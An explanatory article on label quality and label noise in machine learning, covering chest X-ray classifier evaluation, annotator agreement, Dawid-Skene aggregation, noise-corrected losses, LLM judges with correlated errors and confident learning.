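# Data quality and dependence on labelled data in machine learning: reliability and hidden technical debt

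## What a model trained on labelled data depends on

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program derives a rule from labelled examples. Spam filters, speech recognisers and programs that read medical scans are all built this way. Each example pairs an input, such as an image or a paragraph of text, with a label, the answer that everyone who later uses the data treats as correct. Programmers write the procedure that derives the rule from the data, but they don't write the rule itself, so a fault in the examples becomes a fault in the finished system even when the code is correct. Engineers who maintain such systems count this among their sources of technical debt, the future maintenance work that results from building something quickly.

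Measuring how well the system works also depends on labels. A claim of "90% accurate" comes from testing the system on a second batch of labelled examples, which developers usually gather in the same way as the training data.

### Fitting a classifier to chest X-rays

ChestX-ray14, a public dataset from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Each image carries labels for 14 findings, among them pneumonia and edema (fluid in the lungs), which software extracted from radiologists' reports. Converting a report into labels is sometimes simple. In a similar collection, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), the report line "No evidence of acute cardiopulmonary process" becomes the label "No Finding". But the conversion can also lose information. *CheXNet* (2017),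 which presented an early pneumonia detector, counted every NIH image without a pneumonia label as negative, whether the radiologist had ruled out pneumonia or simply not mentioned it.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a neural network on this dataset. For each image the network produces 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one per finding. A loss function turns the distance between each number and its label into a penalty. With the common choice, cross-entropy, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded answer. If the label is "edema" and the network outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it outputs 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training adjusts the network's millions of internal weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the n training examples:

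average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f is the network, x an image and y its label. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this procedure empirical risk minimisation. The formula includes the recorded label but not the true state of the patient's lungs. When a label is wrong, each step pushes the network towards the wrong answer as strongly as it would towards a right one, so label noise (disagreement between recorded and true answers) matters from the start.

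A network with millions of weights can also do well on its training examples by memorising them, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. The remedy is to keep some examples out of training and test the network on them, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" of machine learning. Chapagai and colleagues divided their data into three parts.

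The researchers used a training set of 76,491 images to fit the network's weights and a validation set of 13,795 images to choose between versions. They kept the version from the seventh of twelve passes through the training data because it had the best validation score. They also used the validation set to choose the cut-off above which the network's output counts as a positive finding. The best of several versions tends to have a validation score that is too high, because it was chosen partly for luck. The test set of 21,834 images gives an estimate without this bias. The bias was small here, since the network scored 0.846 on validation and 0.847 on test. These scores are AUROCs, the probability that the network ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, averaged over findings. The researchers also divided the data by patient, so that no patient's X-rays appeared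 in both the training and test sets.

### True error and its estimate

The quantity that a hospital cares about is the true error, the expected loss over the whole population of images that the classifier might meet:

R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

X is an image drawn at random from that population, and Y is its correct answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability of a mistake. Nobody has the whole population, so developers cannot compute R(f) and instead estimate it by the share of mistakes among n test examples.

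How far off might the estimate be? Let p be the classifier's accuracy. Each test example then behaves like the toss of a coin that comes up "right" with probability p, and one such toss has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent tosses divides the variance by n, and the standard error is its square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of a measured score and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or 0.0095, so the interval is plus or minus 1.9 percentage points. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. *Pediatric Pneumonia Detection from Chest X-Rays* (2026) describes a popular dataset that came with 5,216 training images, 624 test images and 16 validation images. At 90% accuracy,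 the interval is about 2.4 points either way for the test set and nearly 15 for the validation set, which is too small to be much help in choosing between two versions of a model.

The n in the formula counts independent examples, and images of the same patient are not independent. At 90% accuracy, 21,834 independent X-rays would give a margin of error of 0.4 points. But the NIH test images come from 6,161 patients, and if the model classified either all or none of each patient's images correctly, the margin would be at least 0.75 points. Grouping had a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, where Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when accounting for the grouping and 0.44 when ignoring it.

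Accuracy can also be the wrong measure when a finding is rare. Only 484 of the NIH test images, about 2%, carry the edema label, so a program that always answered "no edema" would be 97.8% accurate. Researchers instead report sensitivity, the share of images labelled with the finding that the classifier flags. The network's sensitivity for edema was 0.424, with a margin of error of more than four percentage points because it is calculated from only those 484 images.

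### Three assumptions behind the score

The standard error covers the luck of which examples landed in the test set. It covers nothing else. Before anyone can read a test score as a forecast of performance in use, three assumptions have to hold:

1. The labels are right. If they are not, the classifier gains credit for repeating the labellers' mistakes and loses it for correct answers.
2. The test examples are independent of training and of model choice. If they are not, a problem known as leakage, the score comes out higher than anything users will see.
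3. The examples met in use resemble the test examples. If they do not, the score may still describe the old population perfectly while the classifier fails on the new one.

Chapagai and colleagues found that their classifier missed nearly all cases of edema in a new population. They ran the network, unchanged, on 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital that panels of radiologists had labelled. Its sensitivity to edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008, and it flagged only one of 121 patients' images with edema. It still ranked images with edema above images without it fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. The cut-off had failed to transfer, and the researchers recommend resetting it on a local sample before use. Several things differed between the two hospitals, including the patients' ages, the camera angle and the source of the labels, so the result does not isolate a cause. On X-rays from two hospitals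 in Hanoi, however, the average AUROC over the ten findings that could be compared rose from 0.829 to 0.893, which the researchers think fits with cleaner labels there.

No amount of testing on NIH images would have revealed the Stanford problem, because a test score estimates how often the classifier's answer matches the recorded label on images from the same pool as the training set. Suppose the extraction software misreads one stock phrase, so that 5% of images, all of a recognisable type, carry the wrong label in both the training and test sets. A network that learns to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, scores 100% but is right on only 95% of images. It would be chosen over a network that is right on every image, which scores 95%, and a larger test set would only increase confidence in that choice.

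Ordinary good practice makes the training and test sets even more alike. Chapagai and colleagues generated 50 candidate splits and kept the one that spread the findings most evenly between training and test. That is sensible if the aim is a stable estimate for NIH patients. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes an older case, the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. In the source data, US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again, so scores on the benchmark cannot measure how well a program trained only on the employees' handwriting reads the students'. Finding a fault shared by both sets requires evidence from outside the pool, such as labels from a second group of labellers or images from another hospital.

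### What "data quality" means

Most definitions of data quality go back to Wang and Strong, who defined it as fitness for use by the people who consume the data. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) still starts from their wording. Under this definition, quality depends on both the data and its purpose, so the same X-rays can be good enough for ranking patients by urgency but too poor for setting a cut-off.

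Wang and Strong divided data quality into 15 dimensions, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 25012, lists 15 characteristics of its own. Four dimensions appear in nearly every list, and the table below defines them much as *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) does. Representativeness is a particular concern in machine learning, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which covers systems that need safety approval, treats it and quality as parts of one problem. On accuracy, *Deep Generative Classifiers for Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Chest X-ray Images* (2018) cites an estimate that more than 90% of the ChestX-ray14 labels are correct. The table's timeliness example is invented, and its other examples come from the hospitals that Chapagai and colleagues compared.

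| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recorded values match the true ones | Up to a tenth of the NIH labels may be wrong |
| Completeness | Every expected value is present | The Hanoi test set gives the patient's age for 468 of 3,000 images |
| Consistency | Records do not contradict one another and fit with other data | NIH has separate labels for "mass" and "nodule"; Stanford has one, "lung lesion" |
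| Timeliness | Data arrive soon enough after the event | A hospital changes scanners in March and has no labelled images from them until October |
| Representativeness | The data resemble the cases met in use | In every Hanoi image the beam passes from back to front; in 38% of the NIH test images it passes from front to back |

Accuracy in this sense corresponds to the assumption that the labels are right, while timeliness and representativeness affect whether the examples resemble those the model will be used on. None of the five rows in the table covers independence between training and test data, so a dataset can do well on all five and still yield a false score if the same patient appears in both sets.

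### Labels in large language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also depend on labelled data. Most of their training consists of predicting the next word in a large body of text, where the text itself supplies the answer. This produces a model that continues text, including harmful or useless text, and developers rely on labels to turn it into something people can use. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One such company, Mercor, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

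Some of these labels are preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the standard method, in which people rank several of a language model's outputs. Developers train a reward model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model depends on its labels just as the X-ray classifier does, but the labels are judgements such as "A is better than B" instead of findings such as "edema". These labels are unreliable too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

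For mathematics and programming, developers mostly use answer keys and automatic tests. A checker compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code on a set of trial inputs, and the verdict serves as the label. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how such checkers go wrong. A crude checker will reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In one audit, four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Code checkers tend instead to accept wrong answers. On 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, a deliberate search found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

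In fields without an answer key, such as legal or medical advice, the two main forms of supervision are preferences and rubrics, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). A rubric is a list of criteria, and another language model, the grader, usually decides whether a response meets each one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters by training small models with different ones. Results followed grader quality less closely than one might expect. On medical questions, a model trained with one grader reached 0.46, while the same model trained with another reached 0.37, although the second grader agreed more closely with the reference judges. Two inexpensive choices of grader lowered scores by only one to three points on average. Bad graders did cause harm, however, and the smallest model scored well below its starting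 point after training with a weak one.

These scores also depend on labels. The reference judges were three leading language models, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that the three may share biases. Two human experts reviewed 50 verdicts by one of the judges and found no errors. This offers some reassurance, but a judge with a 5% error rate would still get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

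## How labels are made, and what wrong ones do in training

Unlike ChestX-ray14, most datasets have no reports from which software could extract labels, so developers pay people or, increasingly, use language models to answer a question about each example. Mistakes can occur at every step, and some kinds harm training far more than others.

### From a question to a recorded label

The first step in labelling is to choose the list of possible answers. A bad list creates errors that no annotator can avoid. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, has one class for "laptop" and another for "notebook computer", so two careful people can give the same photograph different labels.

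The next step is to write guidelines that tell annotators how to handle doubtful cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a relabelling of ImageNet in which the team had to revise its guidelines repeatedly during the work. The team first asked annotators to mark every object in a picture, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked, so it changed the rule to cover only objects that a viewer notices at once.

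Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk supply many labellers quickly, but the guidelines must be complete before work starts and are hard to update afterwards. Volkov and colleagues instead trained seven annotators in-house. Each annotator worked on one group of related classes at a time, studying the images and writing a working definition of each class before labelling anything. The researchers reviewed the labels as work progressed and later had the annotators recheck finished images against the final guidelines. They cite a finding that for fine distinctions, such as those between similar species, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

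### Measuring agreement

Developers usually have several people label at least some of the same examples, to see how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose two radiologists each report pneumonia in 10% of images. If they picked those images at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of all images. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

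κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If the radiologists agree on 90% of images, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works with any number of annotators and with missing answers.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), four people graded 48 language model answers to mathematical and medical questions. The average kappa between two graders was 0.63 on the 38 complete answers, but 0.14 on the ten that were cut off by a length limit. This suggests that low agreement can come from a bad question as well as from bad annotators. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, since annotators who all follow the same mistaken guideline will agree perfectly.

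### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

The simplest way to merge several answers is to take the most common one. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine annotators, this rises to 98.0%, because independent mistakes rarely fall on the same example.

Adding annotators does not reduce a bias that they all share. Suppose the nine annotators are still each right on 80% of images, but half of their mistakes fall on one type of image, which makes up a tenth of all images and which the guidelines lead all of them to misread. The majority is then right on 89.9% of images, and adding annotators cannot raise this above 90%.

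Majority vote also gives a careless annotator as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene published a remedy in 1979. Their model gives each annotator j a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities πⱼ(k, l) that this person answers l when the truth is k. If the annotators' mistakes are independent once the true class is fixed, the probability that an example belongs to class k is

P(k | answers) ∝ p(k) × π₁(k, l₁) × … × πₘ(k, lₘ)

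where p(k) is the share of examples in class k, m is the number of annotators and lⱼ is annotator j's answer. Nobody knows the confusion matrices at the start, so the procedure alternates between two steps. It can begin with the majority-vote labels and count how often each annotator departs from them, which gives a first estimate of the matrices. The formula then gives new probabilities for every label, those give new matrices, and so on until the numbers settle. No answer key is necessary.

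In one example, "edema" and "no edema" are equally common. An annotator who is right 95% of the time answers "edema", and two who are each right 60% of the time answer "no edema". The formula gives 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for edema and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for no edema. The probability of edema is therefore 0.152/0.170, or 89%, so the method's label is "edema" even though the majority answered "no edema".

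The weak point of the Dawid-Skene method is its assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. If two poor annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement looks like accuracy and the method gives them more weight. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the method on nine language models from seven model families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Majority vote among the models matched it on 72.0% of items, Dawid-Skene on 70.7%, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, majority vote would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, Dawid-Skene changed the result by less than one percentage point.

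A formula from survey statistics converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of independent voters:

effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/φ, about 2.6. Kohli estimated that panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on similar data, though that estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

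Newer methods try to model the shared bias. *JABER* (2026), which proposes its own method for checking existing labels, reports that one of them, CARE, separates the quality of a label from factors that sway several automatic judges at once. Kohli doubts that such methods can gain much, since the three most closely correlated pairs of models all came from different developers. Errors are hard to detect when all the models agree. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, and there is no way to tell from the votes alone which answers were wrong.

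### Labels that measure something else

Developers sometimes skip annotators and use an existing number as a stand-in for the one they want. Such a proxy label can be accurate and still be wrong for the purpose. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that large US health systems and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. The developers wanted to predict health needs, but they trained the program to predict medical costs, which insurers record carefully and which generally rise with illness.

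Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's risk scores with the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for its care programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Race was not among the program's inputs. The gap came from using cost as the label. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a program that predicted costs correctly was bound to underrate their needs. The researchers point to barriers to reaching care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients as reasons for the lower costs.

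The researchers found the problem because they had a measure of health separate from cost. Testing the program against more cost data would not have exposed it, because the score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

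They also trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer to change the label to an index combining health and cost, and changed nothing else. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Some gain was inevitable because the new label included health, which was also used to measure the disparity, but the experiment does show that the choice of label caused most of the disparity.

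### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers sort wrong labels by what the chance of an error depends on:

- Random noise: every label has the same chance of being wrong.
- Class-dependent noise: the chance depends on the true class. Annotators might miss pneumonia more often than they imagine it.
- Example-dependent noise: the chance depends on the example itself. A stock phrase that the extraction software misreads has this effect, and so does a cost label that understates the needs of one group of patients.

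A noise matrix describes the first two kinds. With two classes, it needs only two numbers: ρ₊, the probability that a truly positive example is labelled negative, and ρ₋, the probability that a truly negative example is labelled positive. The values below are invented.

| True state | Recorded as pneumonia | Recorded as no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1 − ρ₊ = 0.7 | ρ₊ = 0.3 |
| No pneumonia | ρ₋ = 0.1 | 1 − ρ₋ = 0.9 |

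Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out what such a matrix does to the best possible classifier. With clean labels and unlimited data, that classifier reports pneumonia whenever its probability is above 1/2. With noisy labels and unlimited data, it does so only when the true probability is above

(1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

If the two rates are equal and below one half, the threshold is again 1/2. Random noise therefore leaves the ideal rule unchanged, and enough data can make up for it. With the rates in the table, the threshold becomes 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The classifier then predicts no pneumonia for every patient whose probability of having it is between 50% and 67%, and a larger dataset with the same noise only makes it do so more consistently.

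### Correcting the loss

Developers who know the two rates can undo class-dependent noise by changing the loss function. Write L(+) for the ordinary loss when the label is "pneumonia" and L(−) for the loss when it is "no pneumonia". Natarajan and colleagues look for a corrected loss L* that equals the ordinary loss on average, once the random flips are taken into account:

(1 − ρ₊) L*(+) + ρ₊ L*(−) = L(+)

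ρ₋ L*(+) + (1 − ρ₋) L*(−) = L(−)

The left side of the first line is the average corrected loss for a patient who has pneumonia and whose label is right with probability 1 − ρ₊. The second line is the same for a patient without it. Solving the pair gives

L*(+) = [(1 − ρ₋) L(+) − ρ₊ L(−)]/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

L*(−) = [(1 − ρ₊) L(−) − ρ₋ L(+)]/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The corrected loss is unbiased because, for any fixed network, its average over noisy labels equals the average loss that clean labels would give.

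Suppose the network gives a patient a 0.8 probability of pneumonia. With cross-entropy, L(+) is 0.223 and L(−) is 1.609. Using the rates in the table, L*(+) is (0.9 × 0.223 − 0.3 × 1.609)/0.6, or −0.470, and L*(−) is (0.7 × 1.609 − 0.1 × 0.223)/0.6, or 1.840. If the patient has pneumonia, the label is positive 70% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.7 × (−0.470) + 0.3 × 1.840 = 0.223, the same as the clean loss. Without the correction, the average would be 0.639, nearly three times the clean loss.

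The correction widens the gap between the two possible losses from 1.39 to 2.31, so each example gives a noisier signal and training needs more examples. As the sum of the error rates approaches 1, the divisor approaches zero, and at 1 the recorded labels carry no information. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by trying several values on held-out data, rather than assuming they knew them. On an artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong.

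The method does not cover example-dependent noise, because no single pair of rates describes it. Its guarantees hold only for bounded losses and for families of rules that are not too flexible. In the worked example, L*(+) falls without limit as the network's output approaches 1, so a network that can memorise its training set could keep lowering its loss without learning anything about lungs.

### Clean labels first, wrong labels later

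Neural networks can memorise wrong labels across an entire training set. Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with no change to the training settings. On new images they were wrong about 90% of the time, the same as guessing. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, training error still fell to zero, and test error rose with the share of corrupted labels.

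The result puzzled learning theorists, who had explained good performance on new data by the limited range of rules a method can fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats the result as evidence that networks have no such limit in practice, yet do well on natural data. The result also means that a perfect fit to the training set is no evidence that its labels are right.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) showed that a network trained on partly wrong labels first learns to predict the true class, even for many of the mislabelled examples, and later memorises the wrong labels. The paper also proved that this happens in simple linear models. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples of a class push the weights in a similar direction, while scattered errors push in many directions and largely cancel. Once the network fits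 the correct examples well, they contribute little to the loss, and the mislabelled ones cause most of the remaining change in the weights.

Stopping training early can therefore keep the network from learning some of the wrong labels, as *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) notes. It is hard to know when to stop, because the overall training score does not show how closely the network has fitted the wrong labels. Correct labels must also be the majority within each recorded class, according to *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021). If a vague guideline put more wolves than dogs into the class "dog", the network would learn the wrong rule first, and stopping early would preserve it.

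Wrong labels do harm, yet large datasets with many of them often train good models. Up to a tenth of the ChestX-ray14 labels may be wrong, for instance, but the network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on them still ranked X-rays from Hanoi well. This is partly because scattered errors mostly cancel out and a big enough dataset can absorb them, though errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out.

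Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small model to sort messages, for example by the department that should handle them. A language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training examples, and the trained model's accuracy on 1,065 test items was 86.9%. To compare two kinds of labelling error, they then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones, chosen either at random or as the option that models most often confuse with the right answer.

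| Share of labels replaced | Kind of error | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 |
| 20% | Confusable option | −7.4 |

At the same error rate, confusable errors lowered accuracy more than twice as much as random ones. The drop at 10% is too small to distinguish from no effect, but at 20% random noise lowered accuracy by somewhat more than the 2.1 points lost by discarding half of the training data. Each row of the table comes from a single training run. The researchers also used the test items to identify the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of error. Random noise might also lower accuracy less in a dataset with more than the 2,818 examples used here.

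### Noise in preference data

Preference labels contain both random and systematic errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists simple mistakes, annotators whose standards drift over time, a preference for longer answers, and pairs in which neither answer is better for everyone. Simple mistakes average out over many pairs, but a preference for length persists, and a reward model trained on such labels learns to treat length as quality. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed many majority verdicts on harmfulness, which suggests that even combined labels can be fragile.

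Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which test preferences between answers. They collected responses from 114 models and flagged 874 items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the recorded answer. A check that relied on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 found that 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or had no clear best answer. The errors came mainly from automatic rules for building the dataset, mistakes copied from older datasets, and pairs of answers that are too close to call. Land and Bikel think close pairs may still be useful in training, where the noise averages out, but not in a test.

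The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, which may have included the benchmark items. They may instead have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this type, and the responses alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

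### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling, and on some tasks they do it well. Volkov and colleagues re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, disagreed with their trained annotators. In about half of these cases, the annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the automatic grader agreed with the human majority slightly more (kappa 0.70) than the human graders agreed with one another (0.63). But when it differed from the majority, it almost always rejected an answer that people had accepted. This noise is class-dependent, and collecting more labels from the same grader would not remove it.

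Different models also give different labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, a dataset for judging whether answers are safe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples, even when both came from the same family. Developers can use these disagreements to find possible errors, but models also commonly make the same errors, which are harder to find. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

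These shared errors distort the labels that one model gives another. Suppose a judge and the model it grades are both wrong on the same 150 of 1,000 questions. If they choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge marks 90 wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which choose among fixed options instead of writing text, and found that the two types made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more capable models.

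Khan and Misri's training data shows how such errors can survive a quality check. The language model wrote a message for a given label, a second pass labelled the message without access to the intended label, and the researchers kept the message only if the two labels matched. This check removes scattered mistakes, but not mistakes that both passes make. A model from another family later disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In about half of the disagreements over multiple-choice labels, it chose the confusable option that had done the most damage in the noise experiment, so the remaining errors may well be of the harmful kind. The trained model agreed with the recorded label on about 60% of the disputed test items, and wherever that label was wrong, the model's mistake was scored as correct.

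## Wrong labels in test sets

A wrong label in a test set causes a correct answer to be marked wrong, and sometimes a wrong answer to be marked correct. Random label errors lower models' scores without changing their ranking, but the ranking can change if models have learned to repeat the errors.

### What random errors do to a score

Take a test with two possible answers, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", in which a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors fall at random. A classifier with true accuracy a can gain a mark in two ways. It can be right on an item whose label is right, or wrong on an item whose label is wrong. Its observed accuracy is therefore

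a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that is right 98% of the time scores 88.4%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86.0%. The better classifier stays ahead, but the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. The smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. When both classifiers are tested on the same items, showing the difference equally clearly takes about 1.6 times as many items (1/0.8²).

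Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for any number of classes k, provided that each wrong class is equally likely to replace the right one:

observed error = e + true error × (1 − ke/(k − 1))

With two classes this is the same formula as before. With 1,000 classes and 10% wrong labels, gaps shrink by only a tenth, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. The researchers tested the formula on handwritten digits after replacing 36% of the labels at random. A network's observed and true accuracy stayed close to the predicted line throughout training.

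They also proved that for any other kind of noise, there is some set of models in which the one that scores best on the noisy labels is not actually the best. Their example compares decision trees of different depths on data where 42% of the labels were wrong and the errors depended on the class. The depth that scored best on the noisy labels had a true accuracy 18% below that of the best depth.

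Neural networks did better in the same study. The researchers used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop training, and in 93% of 60 combinations of dataset and loss function, the result matched or overlapped with the result from clean labels. But they were choosing between versions of one network from a single training run, which had probably learned much the same mistakes. Networks of different designs may differ more in the mistakes they learn.

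### How the order can reverse

Annotators' mistakes often follow a pattern, and a model can learn the pattern from the training set. Let s be the model's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and r the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − e)s + er

Suppose again that 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time and never repeats a wrong label scores 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2%. A model that is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and repeats half of the wrong labels scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5%. The second model looks 2.3 points better, although its true accuracy is at most 90.5%, compared with 98% for the first.

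Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two models if the weaker model reproduces more of them. When a fraction e of the labels is wrong, a model that is one percentage point less accurate on the correctly labelled items can make up the difference by reproducing the wrong label on (1 − e)/e percentage points more of the mislabelled items. That is 9 points when 10% of the labels are wrong, and about 32 points when 3% are. A reversal therefore requires either many wrong labels or two models with similar accuracy. Leading models often have similar accuracy, and at an error rate of 3%, a lead of half a point disappears if the weaker model reproduces 16 points more of the wrong labels.

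### Confident learning

Calculating e or r requires knowing which labels are wrong, and checking every label by hand is expensive. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) proposed a way to choose which labels to check. It works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, as long as the classifier was not trained on the items it scores, since it may have memorised their labels. Developers usually split the data into several parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others.

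The table shows ten invented photographs with the probabilities from such a classifier.

| Photo | Recorded label | Probability of dog | Probability of wolf | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 0.96 | 0.04 | Dog |
| 2 | Dog | 0.92 | 0.08 | Dog |
| 3 | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
| 4 | Dog | 0.88 | 0.12 | Dog |
| 5 | Dog | 0.84 | 0.16 | Dog |
| 6 | Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | Wolf |
| 7 | Wolf | 0.28 | 0.72 | Wolf |
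| 8 | Wolf | 0.38 | 0.62 | Wolf |
| 9 | Wolf | 0.60 | 0.40 | Neither |
| 10 | Wolf | 0.94 | 0.06 | Dog |

The method first sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that class across the items labelled with it. Here the threshold is 0.80 for dogs and 0.45 for wolves. The classifier tends to give wolves lower probabilities, so a photo needs a lower probability to count as a wolf.

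Next, each photo counts towards the class whose threshold it reaches, or the more probable class if it reaches both. Photo 9 reaches neither and drops out. The counts form a matrix:

| Recorded label | Counted as dog | Counted as wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Dog (6 photos) | 5 | 1 |
| Wolf (4 photos) | 1 | 2 |

The method then scales each row up to the number of photos with that label. The second row becomes 1.33 and 2.67, because only three of the four photos labelled wolf were counted. The cells where the label and the count disagree now add up to 2.33 (1 + 1.33), so the method estimates that 23% of the labels are wrong.

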